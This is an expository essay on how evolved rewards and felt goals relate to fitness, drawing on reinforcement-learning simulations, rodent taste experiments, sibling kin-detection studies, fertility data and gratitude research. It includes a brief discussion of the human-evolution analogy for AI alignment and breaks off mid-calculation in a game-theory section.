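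In another of their examples, an investment of x costs x² now and adds 2x later. Each unit of fitness lost in the first period also leads to the loss of another in the second, so total fitness is 2x − 2x². A person who does not foresee the adjustment invests 0.5 and ends up with a total of 0.5. A person who foresees it expects to get used to the present cost soon, so they consider only the later gain of 2x and invest the maximum of 1. This person looks exceptionally patient but ends up with a total of 0. In the model, selection therefore favours people who mispredict their own enjoyment.

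### Wanting and liking

In both models, people choose whatever they expect to enjoy most. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, however, separates "wanting", the motivation to get something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Letrouit (2023), in *The economics of innate rewards*, cites his work as suggesting that liking may not require dopamine, which mostly triggers motivation and learning. Other chemical messengers, including opioids and endocannabinoids, also help the brain process reward. If wanting and liking depend on different processes, one could increase without the other, and an animal might work harder for a food that it enjoyed no more than before.

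*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) draws a related distinction between reward and reinforcement. Reward involves felt emotion, which lets an animal adjust its actions to how much it currently values an outcome. Reinforcement produces habits by strengthening the link between a situation and a movement, and it doesn't need emotional feedback. Someone who keeps reaching into a bowl of crisps may be acting from habit, in which case the number of crisps they eat is weak evidence of how much they enjoy each one.

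Wanting and liking could differ at a single moment, with no change in the benchmark and no mistaken forecast. In Robson and Samuelson's model, by contrast, utility drives choice in both periods, and a mismatch arises because the scale moves between them.

### Which utility should count

These gaps make it unclear whether some choices are good for the people who make them, such as a move to California that leaves someone no happier. Economists have usually judged such cases by decision utility, which respects people's choices. Burnham points out that welfare economics takes preferences as given, although natural selection produced them. This origin does not show that satisfying a preference is bad for a person, but it removes one reason to trust preferences, the idea that people formed them by working out what would make their own lives go well.

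Many behavioural economists prefer experienced utility and, according to Letrouit, commonly argue that public policy should aim to maximise it. On this view, people should learn to predict their feelings better and choose accordingly. But if Rayo and Becker are right, lasting improvements in a person's circumstances affect happiness only briefly. A government that cared only about experienced utility would then have little reason to prefer steady plenty to steady scarcity. Rayo and Becker note that it might do better with taxes that made incomes rise over people's lives, although this would also fail if people's expectations adjusted to the policy.

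Robson and Samuelson do not endorse either answer. In their model, replacing decision utility with experienced utility can only reduce fitness, so the gap between the two utilities is not evidence that people choose badly by the standard of fitness. They add that people have no moral duty to maximise fitness, and that without that standard there is little reason to single out either utility. Letrouit treats decision utility as a weighted average of expected pleasure and a more deliberate valuation, which can rest on moral values as well as on pleasure. She wants policy to bring the pleasures of commercial products into line with their effect on humanity's survival, and to reduce pressures such as stress at work that make people rely on immediate pleasure. Her proposal depends on a judgement about what matters that does not come from either utility.

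### Searching for the best reward function

Computer simulations can test whether learning from a signal other than fitness leads to more fitness. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which lead to the most reward over time. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) kept the measure of fitness fixed and searched for the reward function whose learners scored highest on it.

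In their first experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. The corners varied from one life to the next, so each animal had to learn where to go. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave these rewards:

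| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry most of the time, so the important difference was in the top row, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because animals that found quenching their thirst too rewarding did not eat often enough.

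The second experiment used two boxes that contained food when closed. The animal had to open a box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the animal could not gain fitness during that time. Of 54,000 reward functions, the best made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box was half open. Animals with this reward function learned to open empty boxes and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Animals rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. To an observer, the box-opening in the first half of life would have looked like play.

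The animals could have learned to value drinking as a means to eating, because the learning algorithm passes value back from rewards to the steps that lead to them. But this takes time and a life is finite, so the built-in penalty was useful. It compensated for slow learning, much as the bonus in Samuelson and Swinkels's model compensates for poor judgement.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the same approach to study habituation and comparison. Their reward function was

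f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward set by the task, such as 1 for each step spent at the food. Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from its action, so the second term shrinks as the agent gets used to success. The number ρ is an aspiration level, and the third term compares the reward with it. The researchers searched over the three weights and the aspiration level, and scored each agent only by its total task reward. The average scores for the best agent of each type, on a grid of 49 squares, were as follows:

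| What the agent's reward depends on | Food stays put | Agent moved away after each meal | Food changes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1,322 | 383 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 385 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 772 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 757 | 2,846 |

Lives lasted 2,500, 12,500 and 5,000 steps in the three columns, so scores are comparable only within a column. Comparison helped in all three settings. Adding expectation to comparison helped only when the food moved. That improvement, 177, was small next to the standard deviations of 540 and 588.

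Dubey and colleagues use a row of four squares with food at the far end to explain why comparison helps. With an aspiration level of 0.95, each empty square gives a reward of −0.95. The agent soon rates visited squares below unvisited ones, which it still rates at 0, so it keeps moving until it finds the food. An agent that relies on the task reward rates every empty square at 0 and wanders. Moderately unhappy agents performed best. With a much higher aspiration level, agents become pessimistic about everything and may learn poor strategies, while an agent with a level of −0.1 is pleased with empty squares and will probably never find the food.

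These simulations support comparison for a different reason than Rayo and Becker's. Dubey and colleagues' agents can easily feel small differences, and they benefit from comparison because dissatisfaction makes them explore. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast on the four squares assumes an agent with no other incentive to explore, such as a bonus for novelty. Their results therefore show that comparison can improve a simple learner, but not that it is the best way to improve one. Their aspiration level also stays fixed throughout an agent's life, whereas Rayo and Becker's benchmark moves.

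### Whether one number is enough

All of these models assume that a single number can represent how well an organism is doing. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) dispute this in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They accept that an organism can combine many drives into one total. But they argue that some drives work as limits, because body temperature or acidity can become lethal and the organism needs to stay within a safe range rather than maximise anything.

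They give the example of an animal that must gather food while limiting its risk of death. Suppose foraging carries a 2 per cent risk of death each day, resting carries none, and the animal must keep its average daily risk to 1 per cent. It does best to forage on half the days. No single reward function would make that mixture strictly better than both foraging every day and resting every day. If foraging earns more reward on average, the animal should always forage, and if it earns less, the animal should always rest.

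This point is sound for goals with such a budget, but it is less clear that organisms have such goals. An animal selected for expected offspring would do best to weigh each risk against the food it brings, and a single number can represent that trade-off. Hamidi and Deacon would answer that evolution does not simply maximise fitness, since organisms need only do well enough to persist and can escape competition by finding new niches. They also argue that accounts of reward based on the body's need for balance must still explain where the target values came from, and ultimately rely on evolution to do so. More speculatively, they suggest that something like natural selection could operate on patterns of brain activity. If it did, reward functions might change within a lifetime by a process like the one Singh and colleagues used across lifetimes.

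Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, starts by observing that organisms do not get a reward function from nature. He reviews rewards that an agent can compute from its own observations, such as those for curiosity or for control over what happens next. An agent rewarded for control may settle in a small area where it can reach many different states, and stop exploring. Belikov proposes to test whether scarce resources would prevent this by forcing the agent to keep moving. He offers a research agenda rather than results, so it remains unknown whether such rewards would produce animal-like behaviour without the help of a search guided by fitness.

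### What enjoyment tells an observer

On Rayo and Becker's account, an observer cannot read a person's utility function directly from their enjoyment. A forager who gathers 50 fruits after a run of 40s may be delighted, while another who gathers 80 after a run of 90s may be miserable, though both would choose 80 over 50. An observer who used their enjoyment to measure utility would wrongly conclude that 50 is better than 80. To correct this, the observer would need to know each forager's benchmark, which can depend on her past harvests, her neighbours' harvests and what she thinks she could have achieved. Even then, if her enjoyment rose almost in a single step at the benchmark, it would show whether she had beaten the benchmark but not by how much.

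Choices can be more consistent than feelings. Robson and Samuelson note that the people in their model choose as if they were maximising one stable quantity, fitness, even though their enjoyment of the same total varies with what came before. Agents that make the same choices can also differ in how much they enjoy the results. In Dubey and colleagues' comparison term, the aspiration level reduces the reward by the same amount at every step, so it does not change which long-run course of action is best. Once they had finished learning, an agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 and an agent with none could both stay at the same food for the rest of their lives. The first would receive a reward of 0.05 at each step and the second a reward of 1, and an observer who relied on these rewards would conclude that the food was worth twenty times as much to the second.

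## Experiments that separate a felt goal from fitness

Ripe fruit is sweet, contains sugar and supplies energy, so an animal that eats it may be after any of these. Watching it eat more fruit will not show which. An experimenter can test this by separating a cue from the benefit that normally comes with it, for example by offering sweetness without sugar, and seeing which one the animal's behaviour tracks.

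An animal that keeps choosing the cue may value the cue itself, or it may want the benefit and not have noticed that the cue no longer brings it. Yudkowsky's agent, who gave his sister penicillin to save her life, would give her sugar pills if someone had secretly swapped the bottles. The most informative experiments therefore give the animal time to discover the change, or study people who already know about it.

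### Sweetness without calories

Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy and passes through the body chemically unchanged. Psychologists used it to test the theory that animals learn from a reward only if it reduces a biological need. Sheffield and Roby reported in 1950 that hungry rats would still work for saccharin.

Sheffield and Roby's hungry rats kept responding to a sweet taste after many experiences of it had left them no less hungry. A defender of the theory could argue that the rats had learned to like sweetness because sweet food had nourished them earlier in life, but a learned liking should have faded with these experiences. Sheffield and Roby concluded that a sweet taste is rewarding in its own right. Other rats showed no decline in their preference for saccharin after 165 consecutive days of exposure.

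The preference can work against the animal's survival. Valenstein reported in 1967 that well-fed rats preferred glucose solutions of 3 per cent or more to a saccharin solution. But during 30 days on restricted food, rats preferred the saccharin to the 3 per cent glucose, although only the glucose could feed them. He later noted that this does not always happen, but that when it does, the rats may starve needlessly.

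Sweetness does not account for all of sugar's appeal, though. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, compared taste and nutrition in several tasks. Taste alone made animals prefer a food and eat more of it, but their responding for it did not increase over time, whereas their responding for sucrose did.

### Sugar without sweetness

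The reverse experiment uses mice that cannot taste sweetness because they lack a protein called TRPM5. *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues, 2008) reported that these mice still came to prefer sucrose. The researchers repeated the experiment with sucralose, a sweetener without calories. According to Scientific American, normal mice drank more sucralose than water, but the mice without sweet taste did not, so they had not found another way to taste sweetness. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reported a similar experiment, in which two groups of mice without sweet taste showed preferences of 70 and 79 per cent for the side of the cage where they had previously found sucrose. A group that also lacked certain neurons in the hypothalamus showed no preference (50 per cent).

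*Tasteless Food Reward* (2008), a commentary on de Araujo's experiment, attributed the preference solely to calories. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) found a more specific cue. They let mice choose between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations the mice at first found equally attractive. Within 48 hours, the mice were drinking almost only glucose. Neurons that run from the gut to the brainstem responded to glucose in the intestine but hardly ever to the sweetener. A drug that blocks SGLT-1, a protein that carries glucose through the gut wall, greatly reduced the neurons' response, so the response appears to depend on that protein.

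SGLT-1 does not detect calories as such. It also carries MDG, a modified glucose that the body cannot use for energy, but it does not carry fructose or mannose, which do supply energy. Tan and colleagues could therefore separate the signal from the calories:

| Substance | Activates the gut's glucose signal | Supplies energy | Creates a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
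| MDG | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fructose or mannose | No | Yes | No |
| Acesulfame K | No | No | Only over water |

The researchers also intervened directly in the brainstem. They silenced the sugar-responsive neurons in six mice, which still chose sweet drinks over water but never came to prefer sugar to sweetener. In another experiment, eight mice chose between two sugar-free flavoured drinks and took only 18 per cent of their intake from the less sweet one. That share rose to 61 per cent after the researchers added a drug to the less sweet drink that activated the same neurons. In ordinary mice, whose neurons the drug did not activate in this way, the share went from 19 to 21 per cent.

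Tan and colleagues conclude that the system recognises the sugar molecule rather than its calories. The earlier paper *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* suggests that calories matter too. Mice strongly preferred flavours paired with stomach infusions of glucose to flavours paired with infusions of MDG. Glucose entering the vein from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits, while MDG did not. The results are compatible because Tan and colleagues compared MDG with a sweetener, while the earlier experiment compared it with glucose. The gut signal may be enough to make MDG more attractive than a sweetener, while the use of glucose for energy may make glucose more attractive still. Fat has its own route, and *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that it too drives consumption through signals from the gut.

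A mouse drinking sugar water may therefore be responding to a taste, a signal from the gut and the energy it absorbs, each of which would have been a partial guide to nourishment. An observer who watched Tan's mice for the first hour would conclude that they valued glucose and sweetener equally, but one who watched two days later would conclude that they wanted almost only glucose. What the mice wanted need not have changed, because they may have wanted the gut signal all along and needed time to learn which bottle produced it.

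### Siblings and shared childhoods

People cannot observe genetic relatedness, just as mice cannot observe nourishment. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides proposed in *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007) that the mind estimates relatedness from two cues. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. Younger siblings cannot have this evidence about older ones, so their minds rely instead on how many years the two lived together in childhood. The estimate then influences both the willingness to help a sibling and the aversion to sex with one.

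More than 600 people answered questions about their families. One group reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others rated or ranked their disgust at sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked incest between strangers among other wrongs. A correlation of 1 would mean that each answer rose in perfect step with the years of shared residence, and a correlation of 0 that the two were unrelated:

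| Answer | Did not see mother care for the newborn sibling | Saw this |
|---|---|---|
| Help to the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Disgust, by rank | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, by rating (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Moral opposition to incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |

People who had seen their mother with their baby sibling reported high levels of help and sexual aversion toward that sibling, however long the two had lived together. People who had not seen this reported levels that high only after living with the sibling for some 14 to 18 years.

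These are correlations, and families in which siblings spend more years together might also differ in other ways, such as stability or religion. Lieberman and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. Years with a sibling did not predict how generous people were in general. Moral opposition to incest rose with years spent with a sibling of the opposite sex but not with one of the same sex, as one would expect if the opposition came from an aversion to a particular person.

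In these families, the cues and actual relatedness mostly went together, so step-siblings and adopted siblings, whom people know to be unrelated, are more revealing. Among people with older step-siblings or adopted siblings, years together still correlated with help (0.38) and with men's disgust (0.47). If people helped siblings as a means of spreading shared genes, years together should not affect how much they help an unrelated sibling. The samples were tiny (22 and 16 pairs), and both results are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone.

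The results from the larger sample are more mixed. Lieberman and colleagues asked younger siblings whether each older sibling was full, half, step or adopted, and separated the effect of this belief from that of years together. Sexual aversion was associated with years together but not with belief. Help was correlated more strongly with belief (0.29) than with years together (0.12). This weakens the claim that one unconscious estimate of kinship governs both motives and overrides what people believe. It does not show that people help siblings for the sake of their genes, because beliefs about kinship were usually correct and may reflect other cues, such as family resemblance. People may also have absorbed the norm that one should help a sibling.

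Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, retested the two cues' effects on help in six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Both effects replicated, although the replication was not fully independent because Lieberman was one of the researchers. The team also tested whether seeing one's father with a newborn had a similar effect. This cue could have helped ancestors distinguish full siblings from maternal half-siblings, but it made no difference to help. Researchers therefore cannot infer which cues people use just from which ones would have been informative.

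In Taiwan, some families adopted an infant girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. The couple were unrelated and everyone around them expected children, so sexual aversion between them had no genetic benefit. Sznycer and colleagues recount that these couples nevertheless had fewer children and more divorces than couples who had grown up apart. Shepher's research on marriages among people raised together in kibbutzim also suggests such an aversion. Critics have challenged the evidence from both places, and births and divorces are only indirect signs of desire.

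### Wasps that fight for their own prey

The female digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus* stocks a burrow with paralysed katydids, insects related to crickets, as food for her young. Two females sometimes stock the same burrow and fight over it when they meet. In *Do Digger Wasps Commit the Concorde Fallacy?*, Dawkins and Brockmann (1980) used these fights to examine how past effort affects an animal's persistence.

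The Concorde fallacy is named after the airliner, whose builders discovered during design that it would be an economic disaster but continued because they had already spent many millions of pounds (Curio, 1987). That money was gone either way, so only future costs and returns should have counted. Natural selection should likewise favour animals that ignore past investment.

Wasps fight over a burrow according to how many katydids they brought to it, not how many it holds. Coleman and Gross (1992) give the example of a burrow that contains five katydids, two from wasp A and three from wasp B. Dawkins and Brockmann had expected both wasps to fight equally hard, since the winner gets all five. But Fagerström (1982) writes in *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy* that the wasp that has invested less is more likely to give up.

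Dawkins later suggested that such behaviour could be the best an animal can do under certain constraints. If a wasp cannot tell how much a burrow contains, for instance, her best guide may be how much she has put in it herself. That guide is reasonable unless a rival has also stocked the burrow, in which case it misleads her.

The wasp's behaviour therefore has two possible explanations, neither of which requires her to think about descendants. Wasp B may attach extra value to prey she caught herself, or she may value all prey equally and respond as though the burrow held only three. An experimenter could try to distinguish these by showing both wasps the full contents before a fight. If B values all prey equally, the two should then fight equally hard, provided that they can use the information. Without such a test, observers can learn from the fights which quantity governs a wasp's persistence,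 but not whether that quantity reflects what she values or her estimate of what the burrow holds.

### Goals and habits

The wasps also raise the possibility that an animal is not acting for an outcome at all. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever may press it because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine tested this by changing how much the rat valued the food.

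In one version of the experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for sucrose. Later, while the rat has no access to the lever, the experimenter lets it eat sucrose and then makes it ill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything, so the rat cannot be reacting to a new experience of pressing and getting something unpleasant. If it presses less than a rat that was never ill, it must be combining what it learned about the lever with the sucrose's lower value.

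Balleine and Dickinson found that rats can pass this test, but only those that had tasted sucrose again after the illness pressed less. The others kept pressing as though sucrose were still good. Balleine and Dickinson inferred that a rat has to experience its new reaction to a food before that reaction can change what it works for, although Robert Rescorla's later experiments cast doubt on whether this step is always necessary. If Balleine and Dickinson are right, an observer who tested the rats before they had tasted sucrose again would wrongly conclude that the rats valued it despite the illness.

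The experimenter can also reduce a food's value by letting the rat eat its fill. Balleine and Dickinson reported such an experiment in 1998, using two levers that delivered different foods. Both foods were nourishing, and they differed in only one feature of their taste. Once rats had eaten a lot of one food, they worked less for it than for the other. General hunger cannot explain this difference, since it would affect both levers alike. The rats were working at least partly for a taste.

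After very long training, rats often fail the test. They keep pressing for a food they no longer want, so their pressing has become a habit and is weak evidence of the food's current value to them. Habit might also explain why a rat keeps working for saccharin, although it less naturally explains why a rat keeps preferring one bottle to another.

A rat that passes the devaluation test is pursuing the food as a goal, but the goal could still be instrumental. Someone who worked only for money would also stop if the money became worthless. The test therefore cannot identify a terminal value, but an observer can use it to learn which actions are evidence of any value.

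### Contraception and falling fertility

Contraception separates sex from pregnancy much as saccharin separates sweetness from calories. But a rat does not know that saccharin has no calories, whereas people who use contraception usually do so because they know it prevents pregnancy. Their behaviour cannot result from a mistaken belief that sex will lead to children.

The effect on births has been large. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put global fertility at about 2.3 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about 5 in the 1960s. More than half of countries were below 2.1, roughly the rate at which a population replaces itself without migration. South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75. If it stayed there, 100 women would have about 36 daughters and 13 granddaughters.

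Low fertility might still serve fitness if parents with fewer children could give each one a better start and so end up with more descendants. This is plausible where food is short and many children die, but much less so in rich countries, where almost all children survive to adulthood and an additional child rarely endangers the others. A childless person can also raise their fitness by helping relatives reproduce, but that would not explain why the relatives have small families too.

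A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would be eager to donate sperm, which could give him dozens of children with very little effort. Few men try. This counts against the idea that people want descendants without limit, and against the idea that they want sex, status and comfort only as a means to having descendants. It does not show that people have no terminal desire for children, since many parents who use contraception after their second child wanted both children very much.

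### Whether human numbers show that the proxies still work

Yudkowsky thinks modern behaviour clearly departs from fitness. In his example, a liking for chocolate leads to overeating, weight gain, fewer dates and fewer children. The example is only an illustration, but the fertility figures support the broader claim that evolved desires no longer reliably lead people to have more children.

Jacob Cannell took the opposite view in an online post, *Evolution solved alignment*. Researchers in artificial intelligence call a system aligned if it pursues what its designers intended. Some of them cite human evolution as a warning, because selection for reproduction produced minds that want other things. Cannell replied that success should be measured by how the species has done, and that human brains have been a great success by that measure, since there are now more than eight billion people. The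 rise of human intelligence could have led to extinction, for example if people had decided to stop having children, but it did not. He argued that the comparison suggests an artificial intelligence that is slightly misaligned but benefits people enormously.

Cannell's critics answered that humans obviously do not maximise the relative frequency of their genes in the next generation. Cannell considered this the wrong test. He argued that most members of most species leave no descendants, and that selection could not work if all individuals reproduced equally, so one person's failure to have children is no sign that something has gone wrong. He accepted that human minds and genes are imperfectly aligned, but denied that the misalignment was large enough to affect the outcome.

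The two sides are partly measuring different things. Cannell is right that individual childlessness proves little, and that a large population is evidence that human motives led to plenty of surviving children for a long time. But biologists use "fitness" to compare traits within a population. A species can grow while a particular disposition, such as a strong wish for a career, leads the people who have it to have fewer children.

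Total population also responds slowly to changes in behaviour. It has grown largely because fewer children die, and it keeps growing for decades after fertility falls because the large generations born earlier are still having children. The United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If only extinction counts as failure, a population in which every woman had one child would count as a success until it died out.

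Cannell's argument is stronger as a claim about outcomes than as a claim about motives. Before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex and cared for the resulting babies could have had as many children as people who wanted descendants, so we can't infer from population size which they wanted. Contraception made the difference visible, because people of the first kind could now get what they wanted with two children or none.

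## What gratitude responds to and why selection could favour it

In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers argued that selection can favour helping an unrelated individual who is likely to help in return. He imagined a drowning man who has a 1 in 2 chance of dying unless someone jumps in, and a rescuer who runs a 1 in 20 risk of drowning with him. A rescuer who never needed help would only lose by jumping in. But if the two men later change places, each has exchanged a 1 in 2 chance of dying for two risks of 1 in 20, which total about 1 in 10.

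The rescuer benefits from the exchange only if the rescued man, who already has what he needed, returns the favour. Trivers proposed that gratitude regulates this return, and that people should feel more grateful, and reciprocate more, when a favour helped them greatly or required a large sacrifice from the giver.

Animals may repay favours without anything like human gratitude. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues in which 32 pairs of flycatchers could attack an owl near neighbours that had helped them or near neighbours that had refused. Thirty pairs attacked the owl near their former helpers, two stayed at their own nests, and none helped the others. A simple rule about whom to help could produce this behaviour, so it does not show what the birds want.

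### Valuing someone who values you

Michael McCullough, Debra Lieberman and their colleagues have a more specific account of human gratitude, set out in *Benefit valuation predicts gratitude* (Forster, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017). The account relies on what Tooby and Cosmides call a *welfare tradeoff ratio*, the weight one person gives another's welfare relative to their own. If Ben helps Ana only when she gains at least five times what he loses, his ratio for her is about 0.2. If Carl helps her when she gains only two and a half times what he loses, his ratio is 0.4. Ana will not usually know these numbers, but she may feel that Carl likes her more.

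On this account, people feel grateful when they have evidence that someone values their welfare, especially if the evidence exceeds their expectations. Gratitude then raises the value they place on that person's welfare. Suppose that Ben makes a sacrifice to help Ana, and the weight she gives his welfare relative to her own rises from 0.2 to 0.5. She later has the chance to spend 3 units of effort on something worth 10 to him. Before his sacrifice, she would have counted his benefit as 2 and not helped. Now she counts it as 5, so she helps.

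Ana helps Ben because she now values his welfare more, not because she owes him. If she were only returning the favour, she would stop once she had given back as much as she received, but her higher regard for him can lead her to help him many times. An observer who estimated before the favour how much weight she gives his welfare would underestimate how much she will do for him afterwards.

According to Forster and colleagues, Ana benefits because people compete for partners. People have limited time and resources, so they cannot help everyone, and those with the most to offer can choose whom to help. A grateful person bids for her benefactor's future help by thanking him, promising to repay him or helping him in return. As with the aversion to incest, she need not know why the feeling evolved.

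Earlier research broadly fits this account. People report more gratitude when a favour cost the giver something, when the giver acted voluntarily and intentionally, and when the benefit compares well with others on offer. Each is a plausible clue to how much the giver will help in future, which would have mattered to our ancestors' fitness. The comparison with other benefits also resembles the shifting benchmark in Rayo and Becker's model.

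### Testing the account

Forster and colleagues made the less obvious prediction that people would be more grateful for $50 from an acquaintance than for $50 from their mother, because they expect less from the acquaintance and the gift would exceed their expectations by more. Previous studies had found that people expected to feel more gratitude towards distant acquaintances than towards close ones. But those studies compared categories of relationship, and Forster and colleagues wanted to measure the underlying valuation.

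In the first experiment, 524 online workers each thought of one person, such as a parent, a close friend or a stranger. They judged whether this person would give up various sums of money for the participant to receive $75. If a participant thought a friend would keep $45 but give up $35, the switch came at about $40, and the friend's ratio was 40/75, or 0.53. Participants then rated how grateful they would feel for 20 imagined favours from that person, ranging from a joke to a rescue from a burning building. A separate group of 201 people estimated what the favours were worth in money.

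The ratio did not predict gratitude. Larger benefits predicted more gratitude, but a tenfold increase in value added only 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The estimated values may have been too noisy to show stronger effects, since the rescues and jokes had no market price. Forster and colleagues also list average ratings as high as 6.74 for this experiment, although the scale they describe ends at 6, so the experiment's exact numbers deserve little weight.

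The second experiment was larger and simpler. Each of 3,260 participants imagined one gift of between one cent and $1,000 from one person, and answered three questions about gratitude instead of one:

| Change | Added gratitude, in points on a scale from 1 to 6 | Share of variation explained (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Gift ten times larger | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Giver's ratio higher by 1 | 0.38 | 0.005 |

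The prediction failed again, and the small effect of the ratio was in the wrong direction. People expected to be slightly more grateful to those who already valued them.

These results count against the idea that low expectations make people more grateful, but they hardly test whether gratitude follows a *change* in how much someone seems to value them. Participants received nothing, so they had no real evidence to revise their view of the giver. They may also have reported how they thought they ought to feel. Forster and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how valuations change during real events, and pointed to a companion study led by Adam Smith, published later in 2017, that had begun to do so.

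Forster, Pedersen and colleagues (2022) compared ten models of gratitude in *Evaluating Benefits, Costs, and Social Value as Predictors of Gratitude*. The models combined the size of the benefit, its cost to the giver, how much the giver seemed to value the recipient, and how much the recipient valued the giver. In two experiments, with 257 and 208 participants, only the change in how much recipients valued the giver consistently predicted gratitude.

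This supports the account's second claim, that gratitude goes with a higher regard for the benefactor, better than its first, that evidence of the benefactor's regard triggers gratitude. It also leaves unclear how gratitude and regard are related. Gratitude may raise people's regard for a benefactor, a higher regard may make them grateful, or questions about each may partly measure the same attitude. The first sample is the same size as the one in Smith's study, so it may not be new data. Independent replications would be stronger evidence, because this research comes from the same group as the 2017 experiments.

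### Moral norms and learned responses

McCullough helped develop a moral account of gratitude before the valuation account. In *Is Gratitude a Moral Affect?*, McCullough, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2001) compared gratitude with empathy and guilt, and described it as a moral barometer, a response to the perception that one has benefited from another person's moral conduct. The two accounts often predict gratitude in the same cases, because people who make sacrifices for others usually both behave well and value those they help.

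The two accounts make different predictions when the person who behaves better is not the one who shows more personal regard. Suppose a nurse treats every patient with the same admirable care, while a friend at the hospital breaks the rules to move one patient up the queue. That patient should feel more grateful to the nurse if gratitude responds to moral conduct, but more grateful to the friend if it responds to evidence of being valued. The experiments by Forster and colleagues did not include such cases.

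A norm of reciprocity could also make people repay favours whatever they felt. In three experiments published in 2006, Monica Bartlett and David DeSteno arranged for participants to receive real help and later asked them for help with a tedious task. Grateful participants did more for their benefactor than participants in a neutral or cheerful mood, and gratitude explained the difference better than awareness of the norm did. Grateful participants also did more for a stranger who had not helped them, but not if the researchers first reminded them where their gratitude came from. This suggests that their gratitude had carried over to the stranger, since a norm of passing kindness on would still apply after they remembered the original favour.

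A symposium at the Association for Psychological Science (2017) described help for strangers as surprising for evolutionary approaches. Such help is a problem for the idea that gratitude only secures a particular partner's help. It would be less of a problem if our ancestors usually knew whom they were grateful to, because their gratitude would then rarely have been misdirected.

Gratitude might instead be learned. Children may come to feel warmly towards people who are present when good things happen, and parents may reward them for saying thank you. On the simplest version of this view, an accidental benefit should produce as much gratitude as a deliberate one, and the habit of repaying should fade if nobody rewards it. The evidence about intentions counts against the first prediction. But children could also learn that people who help on purpose are more likely to help again, so sensitivity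 to intentions does not show that gratitude is innate. A better test would be to follow people over time and see whether their gratitude survives long periods in which repayment brings them nothing.

Sara Algoe accepts that gratitude evolved but thinks that research has overemphasised exchange. *Find, Remind, and Bind* (Algoe, 2012) argues that gratitude's function is to strengthen a relationship with someone who is responsive to one's needs. Her theory is close to the valuation account, since both explain why gratitude can lead to friendship rather than just repayment. They differ in emphasis, and a thoughtful gift of little value is a useful test of the difference. Algoe's theory implies that such a gift could inspire more gratitude than an expensive one from someone who had not considered what the recipient needed.

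### How a costly motive can spread

If Ana repays Ben when she could have kept everything, she gives up something that might have helped her survive or have children. Selection can still favour her disposition to repay if that disposition makes people more willing to help her.

Consider a game between a truster and a partner. The truster can offer the partner a favour or hold back, and the partner can repay a favour or keep everything. The payoffs are contributions to fitness:

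| What happens | Truster earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Truster holds back | 1 | 1 |
| Truster helps and partner repays | 2 | 2 |
| Truster helps and partner keeps everything | 0 | 3 |

Once the truster has helped, the partner loses 1 by repaying. A grateful partner repays anyway, while an ungrateful one never does. The payoffs are the same whether the grateful partner values the truster's welfare or simply follows a rule of repaying.

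With probability p, the truster recognises the partner's type, and then helps only if the partner is grateful. Otherwise, the truster knows only the proportion of grateful people in the population, x. Helping an unrecognised partner earns 2 with probability x and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2x. Holding back earns 1, so the truster helps an unrecognised partner only if x is at least 1/2.

Both types make the same choices as trusters, so only their earnings as partners can cause one type to spread at the expense of the other. When fewer than half of the population are grateful, trusters help only the partners they recognise as grateful. Grateful partners then earn

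2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

while ungrateful partners always earn 1. Gratitude spreads as long as p is above zero, because it sometimes attracts help and never costs its bearer more than it brings in.

When more than half are grateful, trusters also help partners they do not recognise. Grateful partners now earn 2 every time. Ungrateful partners earn 1 when trusters recognise them and 3 when they do not, which comes to

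1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

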